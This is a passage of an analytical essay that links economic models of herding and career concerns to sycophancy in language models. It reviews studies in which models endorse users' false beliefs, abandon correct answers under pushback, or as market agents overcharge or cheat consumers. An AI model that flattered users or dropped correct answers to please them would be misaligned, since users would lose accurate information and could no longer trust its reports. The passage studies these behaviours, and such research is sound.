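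1. The first person adopts after a high signal and rejects after a low one.
2. Suppose the first person adopted. The second person adopts after a high signal. After a low signal the evidence balances, and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both adopted. The third person is sure that the first signal was high, and thinks that the second probably was. Before looking at her own signal, she puts the chance that the thing is good at 75%. A low signal reduces this to 57%, which is still above one half, so she adopts whatever her signal.
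4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third. He starts from the same 75% and adopts too, as does everyone after him.

This is an informational cascade. If the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even with very poor signals, the probability that a cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9%. When signals are right 70% of the time, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. A person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does only slightly better than one person. If people could see each other's signals as well as their choices, a large crowd would almost always choose correctly eventually.

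People in a cascade know how little evidence it rests on. However many have adopted, the public evidence still gives only a 75% chance that adopting is right. One public report no more reliable than a single private signal can reduce that to 57%, and a person with a low private signal will then reject. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, list other events that can break a cascade, such as the arrival of someone with unusual information or tastes, or news of how earlier choices turned out. They conclude that slow learning and long periods of error are a more sensible prediction than a permanent blockage of learning.

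Critics have also objected that herds disappear when investors can see market prices or choose how much to invest, since the amount reveals the strength of their evidence. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that herds can still form in both cases if investors also choose when to invest.

### Is it necessary that able people agree?

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein argued that reputational herding requires able managers to make at least some of the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment of the same title that this holds only in a special case.

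If able managers in the two-manager example instead err independently, the market judges B only by whether he is right. His reputation is 0.62 if he is right and 0.29 if he is wrong, whatever A did. After A invests and B receives a bad signal, B still thinks a gain and a loss are equally likely. Investing and not investing both give him an expected reputation of 0.45, so he loses nothing by following his own signal.

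This indifference depends on the project being equally likely to gain or lose at the outset. Suppose the initial chance of a gain was 60%. The conflicting signals still cancel, but B now puts the chance of a gain at 60%. Investing is worth 0.48 to him and declining 0.42, so he copies A even without shared mistakes. The honesty condition for a single expert gives the same answer. B can be honest only if the chance of a gain, before he looks at his own signal, is no more than 65%. A's decision to invest raises that chance to exactly 65% if it started at 50%, but to 74% if it started at 60%.

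In general, let α be the initial chance of a gain, p the chance that an able manager receives a good signal before a gain, q the chance that he receives one before a loss, and z the chance that an unable manager receives one in either case. Scharfstein and Stein assumed

z = αp + (1 − α)q.

The equation means that able and unable managers are equally likely to receive a good signal, so a manager learns nothing about his ability from the signal alone. Only one value of α satisfies the equation, and in the symmetric example it is one half. Even if the equation holds for A, it cannot hold for B, because A's choice has changed the odds.

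Richer signals produce herding even in the special case. Ottaviani and Sørensen add a third, blank signal that carries no information about the project. For example, one signal in five might be blank, with even initial odds and able managers who err independently. In the most informative equilibrium, B then invests whatever his signal if A's choice suggests a gain. Even after a bad signal, when he puts the chance of a loss at about 53%, he prefers to invest.

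Ottaviani and Sørensen regard their result as a strength of the theory because reputational herding can explain the correlated errors that researchers had found among security analysts, without assuming that unpredictable events affect all able analysts together. But the result also makes the theory harder to test. When signals are binary and independent, the reputational manager copies because the earlier choice has shifted the odds, as the diner does in Banerjee's example. For suitable payoffs, the two models predict identical choices.

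For other payoffs, a manager who cares only about reputation may choose differently from someone investing his own money. Suppose the initial odds are even, able managers err independently, and the project gains 1.5 or loses 1. A has invested and B's signal is bad. If the money were his own, B would invest whatever his signal, because even a bad one leaves an even chance of success. A manager who cares only about reputation is indifferent, and may reveal his signal by declining. That would help anyone who decides after him, so career concerns can occasionally improve the flow of information. Suppose instead that the project gains 1 or loses 1.5, and that able managers receive the same signal. B then invests as a manager, though he would decline if the money were his own.

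### When the same motive produces contrarians

In all of these examples, B knows no more about his own ability than the market does. Brett Trueman showed in 1994 that advisers who know something about their own ability want to stand out. Ottaviani and Sørensen illustrate this by giving each manager a private hint about himself, either promising or unpromising. Suppose that half of all managers are able and that able managers share the same signal. If a promising manager has less than a two-thirds chance of being able, B copies A. Above two thirds, a promising B would rather show his own signal, because the market will take disagreement as a sign of confidence. Some unpromising managers then also contradict A to pass for promising ones, which wastes information just as copying does.

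When able managers make independent mistakes and are right 80% of the time, the threshold falls from 67% to about 55%. Between about 55% and 67%, herding occurs only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein described.

The market may also pay more for rare talent. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is worth most when he is the only able one. In the two-manager example, suppose B earns 1 if the market concludes that both managers are able and V if it concludes that only he is, with each amount weighted by the probability the market assigns to that case. A has invested, B's signal is bad, and the market assumes that B follows his signal. If B copies A, the market puts the probability that both are able at 37% and the probability that only B is able at 18.5%. If he disagrees, these probabilities are zero and 33%.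 B therefore copies A if V is below about 2.5 and follows his signal if V is between about 2.5 and 11. If V is higher still, he contradicts A even when their signals agree.

A person who has to act on advice can have a similar motive. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers with career concerns contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. This may be because an able person needs less help, so doing without it can look like ability. Even advisers who care only about getting the decision right will distort their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to misuse their advice.

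### Human forecasters and fund managers

Field researchers usually look for herding by comparing people at different stages of their careers, because the market knows less about newcomers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced brokerage analysts were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, similarly found that younger managers' jobs depended more heavily on recent performance and that these managers held more conventional portfolios.

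Closeness to the consensus is weak evidence on its own, because a novice with poor information should rely on other people's forecasts even if nobody is judging him. The finding about dismissals is stronger evidence because it shows that analysts face a penalty for disagreement beyond the penalty for error, and statistical herding doesn't include such a penalty. It still does not prove that the penalty causes the conformity. Devenow and Welch (1996) also caution that many investors may buy the same shares simply because they all received the same news. Hirshleifer and Teoh call this clustering and exclude it from herding because the investors aren't responding to one another.

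*Do forecasters really care about consensus?* avoids part of this difficulty by using a survey of Israeli firms' inflation forecasts in which the organisers controlled what participants were told about the consensus. The firms showed a significant tendency to move away from the consensus, and this tendency varied with the level of inflation. It is hard to tell which contrarian motive, if any, drove them, because a firm answering a survey has less obvious career concerns than an analyst does.

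Researchers also disagree about whether an established reputation makes advisers copy more or less. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* concludes that decision makers with a high reputation copy less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. But John Graham's 1999 study of investment newsletters found that highly reputed newsletters were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a leading newsletter. Both studies find more herding where experts' signals are more closely correlated, as Scharfstein and Stein would expect.

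### Telling the two kinds apart

A copied choice looks the same whatever the motive, so an experimenter has to change something that matters to only one motive, such as by removing the audience or making the earlier choice worthless as evidence. The experimenter can also check whether people ever contradict an earlier choice that their own signal supports.

| Situation | Statistical herding | Reputational herding |
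|---|---|---|
| Nobody will judge the person choosing | Copying continues | The reason to copy disappears |
| The copier knows the earlier choice was random, but the evaluator does not | Copying stops | Copying can continue if the evaluator expects able people to agree |
| The person's own signal supports the earlier choice | The person agrees | The person may disagree in order to stand out |

In the first test, people who choose in private still need a reason to be right, such as payment for accuracy. Otherwise they may copy out of laziness. Copying in private may also be sensible, so the experimenter has to calculate how much weight the earlier choices deserve.

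In the second test, suppose B finds out that A decided by tossing a coin, while the market still believes that A used a signal. B's own bad signal now leaves only a 35% chance of a gain, so he would decline if he were betting his own money at even odds. But if the market thinks able managers see the same thing, investing is worth 0.53 to his reputation and declining 0.39, so he copies A even though he knows A's choice was random. If the market thinks able managers err independently, declining is worth 0.50 and investing 0.40, so he follows his own signal. An experiment like this can therefore confirm that people copy to look able if they keep copying, but it can't rule out career concerns if they stop.

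Statistical and reputational herding also differ in how many people it takes to produce a bad decision. In the simplest models of statistical herding, two people lose nothing by choosing in turn, because the second can infer the first one's signal and so has all the available information. Losses begin with the third person, who cannot tell what the second one knew. Reputational herding can produce a bad decision with only two people, because the second may invest despite contrary evidence that he fully understands.

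## What does a language model gain by agreeing?

A language model probably gains nothing by agreeing in an ordinary conversation. The advisers in economists' models shade their reports because their wages, promotions or reputations depend on what they say. A language model normally has none of these, and its only rewards were the scores that shaped its weights during training. Applying career-concerns models to AI therefore means asking whether past rewards can influence a system's answers in the same way that expected rewards influence an adviser's.

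### Matching the parts

| Part of the economic models | During preference training | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The network whose weights the algorithm is adjusting | The finished network, with fixed weights |
| Evaluator | A rater, or the reward model that imitates raters | The user |
| Private signal | What the network absorbed from its training text, and what it works out while answering | The same, plus anything it looks up |
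| Payoff | The score, which changes the weights | Normally none |
| Reputation | None: each answer gets its own score | The user's opinion of the product |
| Outcome verification | On tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer | Sometimes, but with no consequence for the model |

The first three rows fit reasonably well, but payoff and reputation fit less well. A reward model scores one answer at a time and, unlike the evaluator in reputational cheap talk, keeps no running estimate of the adviser's ability. Preference training looks more like Prendergast's yes-man contract, which pays a worker more when their report is closer to the supervisor's opinion.

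In the yes-man model, the damage depends on how well the worker can guess the supervisor's opinion. In preference training, the user's stated view can help the model guess the rater's opinion, but how much it helps depends on who the rater is. If users rate the answers to their own questions, that view is the rater's own. If a paid stranger rates the answers, the user's view is only weak evidence of the rater's. Agreement then earns a higher score only if the stranger shares the user's view, likes answers that side with the user, or can't tell that the answer is wrong.

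After training, even this payoff disappears. The weights stay the same whatever the user thinks of the answer, and the model usually starts the next conversation without any record of the last. As partial exceptions, some products keep notes about a user between conversations, and a company may use today's ratings to train a later version. But the model that agrees today gets no payoff from that later training.

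The developer does have something like a career. Customers form an opinion of its product and can leave, like the newspaper readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. Career concerns could therefore explain why a company trains its models to be agreeable, even if the models have no such concerns.

### How a score can select agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how preference training turns raters' preference for agreement into agreement by the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before preference training the model endorses it in one answer out of five. Suppose also that raters prefer an answer that endorses the belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first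 to the second. In this example, the difference is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then aims for the highest average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

π(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)),

where π is the original probability, r is the score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the example, this multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. Agreement rises from 20% to 27% if β is 1, to 65% if β is 5 and to 94% if β is 10. If the raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, a β of 5 would have reduced agreement to about 3%.

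For any set of scores, the change in the rate of agreement equals

Cov(A, e^(β r)) ÷ E[e^(β r)],

where A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 otherwise, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's answers. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers get more than their share of the weight that the formula gives to high scores. The derivation doesn't mention anything the model wants. The algorithm makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and when it stops, the tendencies remain in the weights. The same sort of prompt will then produce the same sort of answer with nobody scoring it.

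The size of the effect depends on how often the original model endorsed the false belief. If it had done so in 1% of answers instead of 20%, a β of 5 would raise agreement only to about 7%.

A little training can also make agreement rarer even when more training makes it more common. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are smooth, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are clumsy, and raters prefer the correction 99% of the time. The clumsy answers pull the average score for agreement slightly below the score for correction, so a very small β would make agreement rarer. But a β of 1 already raises it from 20% to 25%, and a β of 5 raises it to 63%, because the clumsy answers nearly disappear and the smooth ones become more common. The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training will follow it only roughly.

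### What raters and reward models prefer

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference-training data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used these features in a statistical model to predict which answer the raters had preferred, with about 71% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

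Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These false answers were unusually good because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The test therefore shows that a reward model can favor polished agreement over a correction, but it gives little indication of how often a reward model has to score such polished answers.

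Human raters made similar mistakes. They generally preferred the helpful corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no obvious reason to please anybody. But they could not look anything up, and a rater who cannot check the facts may reward agreement simply because it is well argued.

Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it was used to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' misattributions of poems and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning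 began.

The formal analysis suggests that such results are mixed because the same reward model favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of several answers from another model. Having more answers to choose from made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

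The three researchers also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater may share the mistake. They did not test this, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 describes a similar case. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

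This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. If the assessment is right, the episode resembles a yes-man contract in which the worker knows the supervisor's opinion exactly. It also shows that approval depends on when and how someone asks for it. People who liked individual answers could still object to the model once they saw its general behavior.

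### Agreement that nobody rewarded

Preference training cannot fully explain sycophancy, because some of it appears before that training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. Nobody had rated the base models' answers, but these models still moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. A system trained to predict text could learn this without an evaluator, because an answer that an expert gives in a document often appears again later.

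The tendency to give way to an objection came instead from further training. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the finished assistants gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

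But this tendency was already present after the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example conversations and nobody compares answers. This may be because many assistants in those conversations apologise and back down. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest at that stage, and preference training then weakened it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. The main experiments used fairly small models and recorded only the letter of the chosen answer, so larger systems that reason before answering may behave differently. Still, these findings make it hard to treat preference training as the single main cause, as most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues did.

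### Three ways to read the behaviour

One explanation for why a trained model agrees with a user's mistake is that it has a fixed goal of winning approval. Training that rewards approval for long enough, across millions of different prompts, might produce this goal because it could replace many separate habits. The model would then seek approval even without a present reward, just as a person can want to be liked without being paid for it. This would explain why models flatter and apologise as well as agree. It is also the most worrying explanation, because a model with this goal would find new ways to win approval in situations its training never covered. If it is correct, career-concerns models apply almost unchanged, with approval in place of the wage. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's private-grader experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because hiding the answer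 from the user made little difference.

Alternatively, the model's preferences may change with the person or role in the prompt. A base model learns to continue text by thousands of kinds of writers, and the person replying to a committed environmentalist is often another environmentalist. The user's words may bring out a character who shares the user's outlook, in which case the model is not hiding a different opinion. Gilg and colleagues found that a model's choices between tasks change when it plays an evil character, which shows that something like this can happen. Such a model would not fit the economic theory, which assumes an adviser with a fixed utility function.

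Agreement may also be a trained habit with no goal behind it. A rule such as "when the user objects, apologise and change the answer" can score well in training even if nothing in the model represents approval. The habit would persist where it serves no purpose, as when a driver reaches for the gear lever in an automatic car. This explanation makes the fewest assumptions, and it fits both the indifference to a private grader and the deference of base models that nobody had rated. If it is right, the mathematics of career concerns describes at most the training process, and changing what the model expects the evaluator to see or reward would have little effect.

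More than one of these readings can apply to the same model. It might defer to experts out of habit, take on a user's politics by shifting to a different character, and praise a business plan because praise wins approval.

### Approval has to be measured separately

The claim that a model maximises the evaluator's approval is empty if the only evidence of approval is what the model does. If the model agrees with users, one can say that they like agreement; if it contradicts them, that they respect candour; and if it hedges, that they appreciate tact. Mathematically, any list of choices maximises some function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever was chosen and 0 to everything else.

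Meloso and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with coloured balls by paying reporters according to the evaluator's estimate, so the researchers knew which report would earn more before they saw what reporters chose. A similar test for a language model would first have independent people rate several possible answers, then check whether the model prefers the ones they rated highest. It should include cases where people approve more of an answer that contradicts them, because a model that agrees out of habit would then behave differently from one that seeks approval.

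Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, supply part of what such a test requires. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. They first ran each version through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

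| Instructions | Correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 82% |
| None | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% |

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. Its average respect rating was 3.7, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the model with no special instructions, which had the highest average satisfaction of the four. In this experiment, a model could lose approval by agreeing less than it does by default, but did not clearly gain any by agreeing more. If a model agreed with users as readily as the strongly sycophantic version without being told to, a desire for approval would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

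The default model's good ratings do not show that approval is its goal, because training that selects for approval should produce a well-liked model whether or not it also gives the model that goal. Instructions to put accuracy first may make a model sound colder as well as less compliant, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of substance from that of tone. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks.

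### Giving an AI agent a payoff or a reputation

Researchers can also write a payoff or a reputation into the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did this with a market for expert services, in which the buyer can't tell what treatment is needed, as with a car repair. GPT-5.1 played all four experts and all four consumers over 16 rounds. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. A full treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A solution was worth 10 to the consumer. Consumers could recognise each expert from round to round in one condition but not in the other, so experts could build a reputation only in the first.

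The table shows how often experts chose the cheap treatment for a big problem, in markets with no other rules. The human figures come from an experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011.

| Experts | Not recognisable | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
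| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

One sentence about the experts' objective had a far larger effect than reputation did. Reputation also affected consumers inconsistently. Over the 16 rounds, it raised their combined earnings from $103 to $184 when the experts had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when the experts were told to be selfish.

A good reputation was worth little in this market, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 cannot respond to career concerns. The agents knew when the game would end. In theory, a selfish expert will cheat in the last round, and consumers should expect this whatever happened before. The expert then has no reason to be honest in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The simulated consumers also paid more attention to low prices than to past cheating. With no stated objective,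 they paid recognisable experts about 4.6 on average, so an expert who treated a big problem properly at that price would have lost 1.4. Reputation here also meant a record of good or bad treatment, whereas the advisers in career-concerns models want to look able.

The strong response to the stated objective is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 receives no money, and a model that behaves selfishly when told to be selfish may only be following an instruction.

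In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested how models choose when an assigned role conflicts with a payoff. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each choosing between a green action and a polluting or passive one. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs were such that if all four made the environmentally harmful choice, none could gain by switching alone. The researchers varied whether each player received a description of its character and whether it saw the full table of payoffs.

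With the descriptions, all four models tested rarely or never reached the harmful outcome, even when shown the table. Without the descriptions but with the table, two Qwen models reached it 65–90% of the time, while a Llama and a Mistral model still rarely or never did. This supports the idea that a model's goals depend on the role it has been given, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the harmful outcome requires all four players, and one activist who insists on campaigning is enough to prevent it. The Qwen models also did not simply pursue the highest payoffs once the descriptions were removed. In scenarios where the payoffs favoured the green outcome, removing the descriptions and showing the table cut the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching a stable outcome from 96% to 17%.

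### A reputation that the agent can throw away

A reputation can discipline an adviser only if the adviser keeps it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse markets in which software agents sell services under identities they can abandon and replace. A better reputation and a longer record bring an agent more business. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take part of the money entrusted to it and then continue under a damaged identity or start a new one.

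Suppose an agent handles $100 of business per period for a 10% fee, and values a dollar received next period at 90 cents today. If it stays honest and its business stays constant, its fees are worth $10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 today. It could instead steal $60 once and earn nothing until a new identity has attracted the same business. Stealing is worth more than honesty if business resumes within eight periods of the theft, and less if it takes longer. If the new identity cost money to set up, business would have to resume sooner for theft to pay.

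A better reputation can increase the temptation to steal, because it raises both future fees and the amount available to steal. At a fee of 10%, an extra dollar of regular business is worth $1 in fees and 60 cents if stolen, so a growing reputation makes honesty more attractive. At a fee of 5%, the same dollar is worth only 50 cents in fees, less than the 60 cents from stealing it, so the temptation grows with the reputation. Gatta and colleagues derive general conditions for this reversal. They also show that an agent with a well-developed reputation is at least as tempted by misconduct if it can keep part of that reputation afterwards as if it has to start from nothing.

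A chatbot is an extreme case of easy identity replacement. After giving one user bad advice, it still has the product's full reputation with the next, so it doesn't need to build a new identity. The company that runs it, rather than the chatbot, receives both the future business and any profit from misconduct. A reputation system for AI agents therefore gives the company a reason to behave well, and can affect the model only if the company changes its training or instructions in response.

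## Does a model's shift toward the user match the theory's predictions?

The shift toward the user only partly matches the theory's predictions. Language models defer more often when they are unsure of an answer, as the economic models predict for an adviser with weak information. But they also defer to textbooks, professors and lookup tools that will never judge them, often more readily than to the user.

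The theory makes five predictions about when a report will move toward the evaluator's view. An honest adviser who treats other people's opinions as evidence would sometimes behave the same way, so the most useful tests are those where the theory predicts different behavior from an honest adviser's.

| Situation | Adviser with career concerns | Honest adviser who treats opinions as evidence |
|---|---|---|
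| The adviser's own information is weaker | Leans further toward the evaluator | Does the same |
| The evaluator is more confident or more powerful | Leans further | Leans further only if the evaluator is likelier to be right |
| The evaluator will check the answer against the truth | Leans less | Behaves as before |
| Someone other than the evaluator states the view | Gives it only its weight as evidence | Gives it the same weight as an equally reliable evaluator's view |
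| The report moves toward the evaluator's view | Private belief moves less than the report | Belief and report move together |

### What a user's opinion is worth

A model can lower its confidence or change its answer without being sycophantic. In the earlier example, a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees with a model about a question with two possible answers. A model that was 90% sure should drop to 86% and keep its answer, while one that was 55% sure should drop to 45% and change its answer.

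If the model counts the user's opinion twice, the 90% falls to 80% and the 55% falls to 35%. The model that started at 90% still gives its original answer, although its confidence has fallen too far. A test that counts changed answers would miss this sycophancy, and would wrongly label as sycophantic the honest model that started at 55% and counted the opinion once. *Pander Score* (2026) argues for a graded measure on similar grounds, because models usually endorse a claim to some degree instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

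*BASIL* tests models against Bayes' rule using the probabilities they state. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of success. It also estimates that one side would make a certain concession in 60% of successful negotiations and 30% of failed ones. After such a concession, the chance of success should be

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

If the correct estimate is 67% and the model says 60%, it has moved too little. If it then says 67% because the user expects success, its error disappears, but for a bad reason. The researchers asked models for such estimates about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable. A user's opinion increased the error where a model had already moved too far and usually reduced it where the model had moved too little. The increase is simple arithmetic, because raising an estimate that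 is already too high makes it less accurate. The overall change is more informative, and it was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from 0.197 to 0.184 for GPT-4o mini and rose from 0.269 to 0.273 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A weakness of this error measure is that its correct figure of 67% gives the user's opinion no weight. If the user knew something about the negotiation, a model that moved to 70% might be right. *BASIL* handles this better in a second comparison, between the user's opinion and a stranger's, which also helps show whether models follow the evaluator in particular.

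### Uncertain models change their answers more often

In the two-signal model of reputational cheap talk, the less accurate the expert's signal, the less lopsided the prior has to be to make honesty impossible. Experts with weak information are therefore more likely to conform.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how consistently seven models answered medical, economics and business questions. They asked each question 100 times for the open models and 50 times for GPT-5.4. They then had the model choose from four possible answers, after which the user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer, depending on whether they had been fully consistent beforehand.

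| Questions | Seven-model average, consistent | Seven-model average, inconsistent | GPT-5.4, consistent | GPT-5.4, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The direction of the shift fits the prediction, although the GPT-5.4 figure for uncertain economics answers is based on only about 30 questions. One model, Olmo 3.1, switched about equally often in both states on two of the four sets.

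Guo and colleagues call switching under full consistency "pure sycophancy" and attribute the rest to uncertainty. In the economic theory, however, an adviser with career concerns also conforms more when unsure, so some switching in the inconsistent group may be sycophantic. Some switching in the consistent group may also be reasonable, because giving the same answer 100 times does not prove that a model is certain, and the user suggested an option that was not among the original four.

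The result also doesn't show that uncertain models move further toward the user. In the two-answer example, the user's opinion divided the odds by 1.5 whether the model began at 55% or 90%, but only the model that began at 55% changed its answer. Dividing the odds by the same amount will always reverse more uncertain answers than confident ones. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how far the model's probabilities move at each level of initial certainty.

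Differences between subjects are weaker evidence still. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim by a supposed expert that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose the expert's option on 9% of questions about global facts and on none in elementary mathematics, a difference the paper attributes to weaker knowledge of obscure facts. But GPT-4 chose the expert's option on 94% of questions in international law, where the paper reports 85% accuracy without the claim.

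### Confidence, expertise and rank

An expert loses more reputation by contradicting a more confident evaluator. Take the evaluator in the earlier example who never learns the truth. If she thinks the high state is 60% likely, an expert who says "low" ends up with a reputation about 0.08 below that of one who says "high". If she thinks it is 80% likely, the gap is about 0.25. The evaluator's power should matter as well, because an employee's promotion depends on the boss whether or not the boss is well informed.

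Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a user's expertise makes a difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with about seven billion weights each in *When Truth Is Overridden*. When a user stated a wrong answer, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. No model's rate varied by more than 4.4% depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner, a practitioner or an expert such as a professor. In one of the models, the internal states for the three levels largely overlapped, so that model may have barely distinguished between them. An honest adviser should also give more weight to an expert's answer, so the result fits neither column of the first table.

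*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that the expertise in that experiment often had nothing to do with the question; someone junior in machine learning might have answered a biology question, for instance. Models may also discount expertise that users claim for themselves. When the prompt instead attributed the wrong answer to a third person with a relevant role, such as a board-certified physician, models deferred more when that person had higher standing. Guo and colleagues likewise found that models switched more when the user seemed more expert. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Anagnostidis and Bulian found that a claim's stated confidence also affects how readily models accept it.

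None of this is good evidence for career concerns, because experts and confident people are often right. The physician in the prompt also won't read the answer. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often as its stated record rose from 20% to 50% to 90% correct, as an honest adviser would.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that all five models tested deferred more when a claim came after the question than when the same claim came before it. Neither kind of adviser would do this, because the order changes neither the evidence nor anyone's power over the adviser. This difference looks like a side effect of how models process text. The models also deferred more to several authorities than to one, which is sensible if the authorities judged independently.

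A better test of career concerns would vary rank and hold knowledge fixed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* treats expertise, confidence and rank as separate dimensions, as this test requires. For example, researchers could tell a model that the user knows nothing about the subject, then describe the user as its supervisor in some prompts and its trainee in others. If the model deferred more to the supervisor, the difference could not come from the supervisor's opinion being better evidence of the truth.

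### When the evaluator will check the answer

When answers are checked against the truth, an adviser with career concerns stops agreeing with errors that the evaluator is likely to discover. In both conditions of their private-grader experiment, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only factual correctness counted, yet the answers still shifted toward the user's false belief. An adviser who expected to be graded on accuracy should have shifted only as far as the user's opinion was good evidence. So a promise of checking does not eliminate deference. The experiment cannot show whether it reduces deference, because they did not vary the chance of discovery.

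Researchers could test this by giving a model the same question and the same mistaken user several times, changing only how the answer will be scored. In one version, only the user's rating would count. In the others, the model would be told that there is a 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% chance of being scored against an answer key instead. An adviser with career concerns would become more honest as that probability rose, while a model that agrees out of habit would not change. The researchers would have to confirm that the model had understood the scoring rule.

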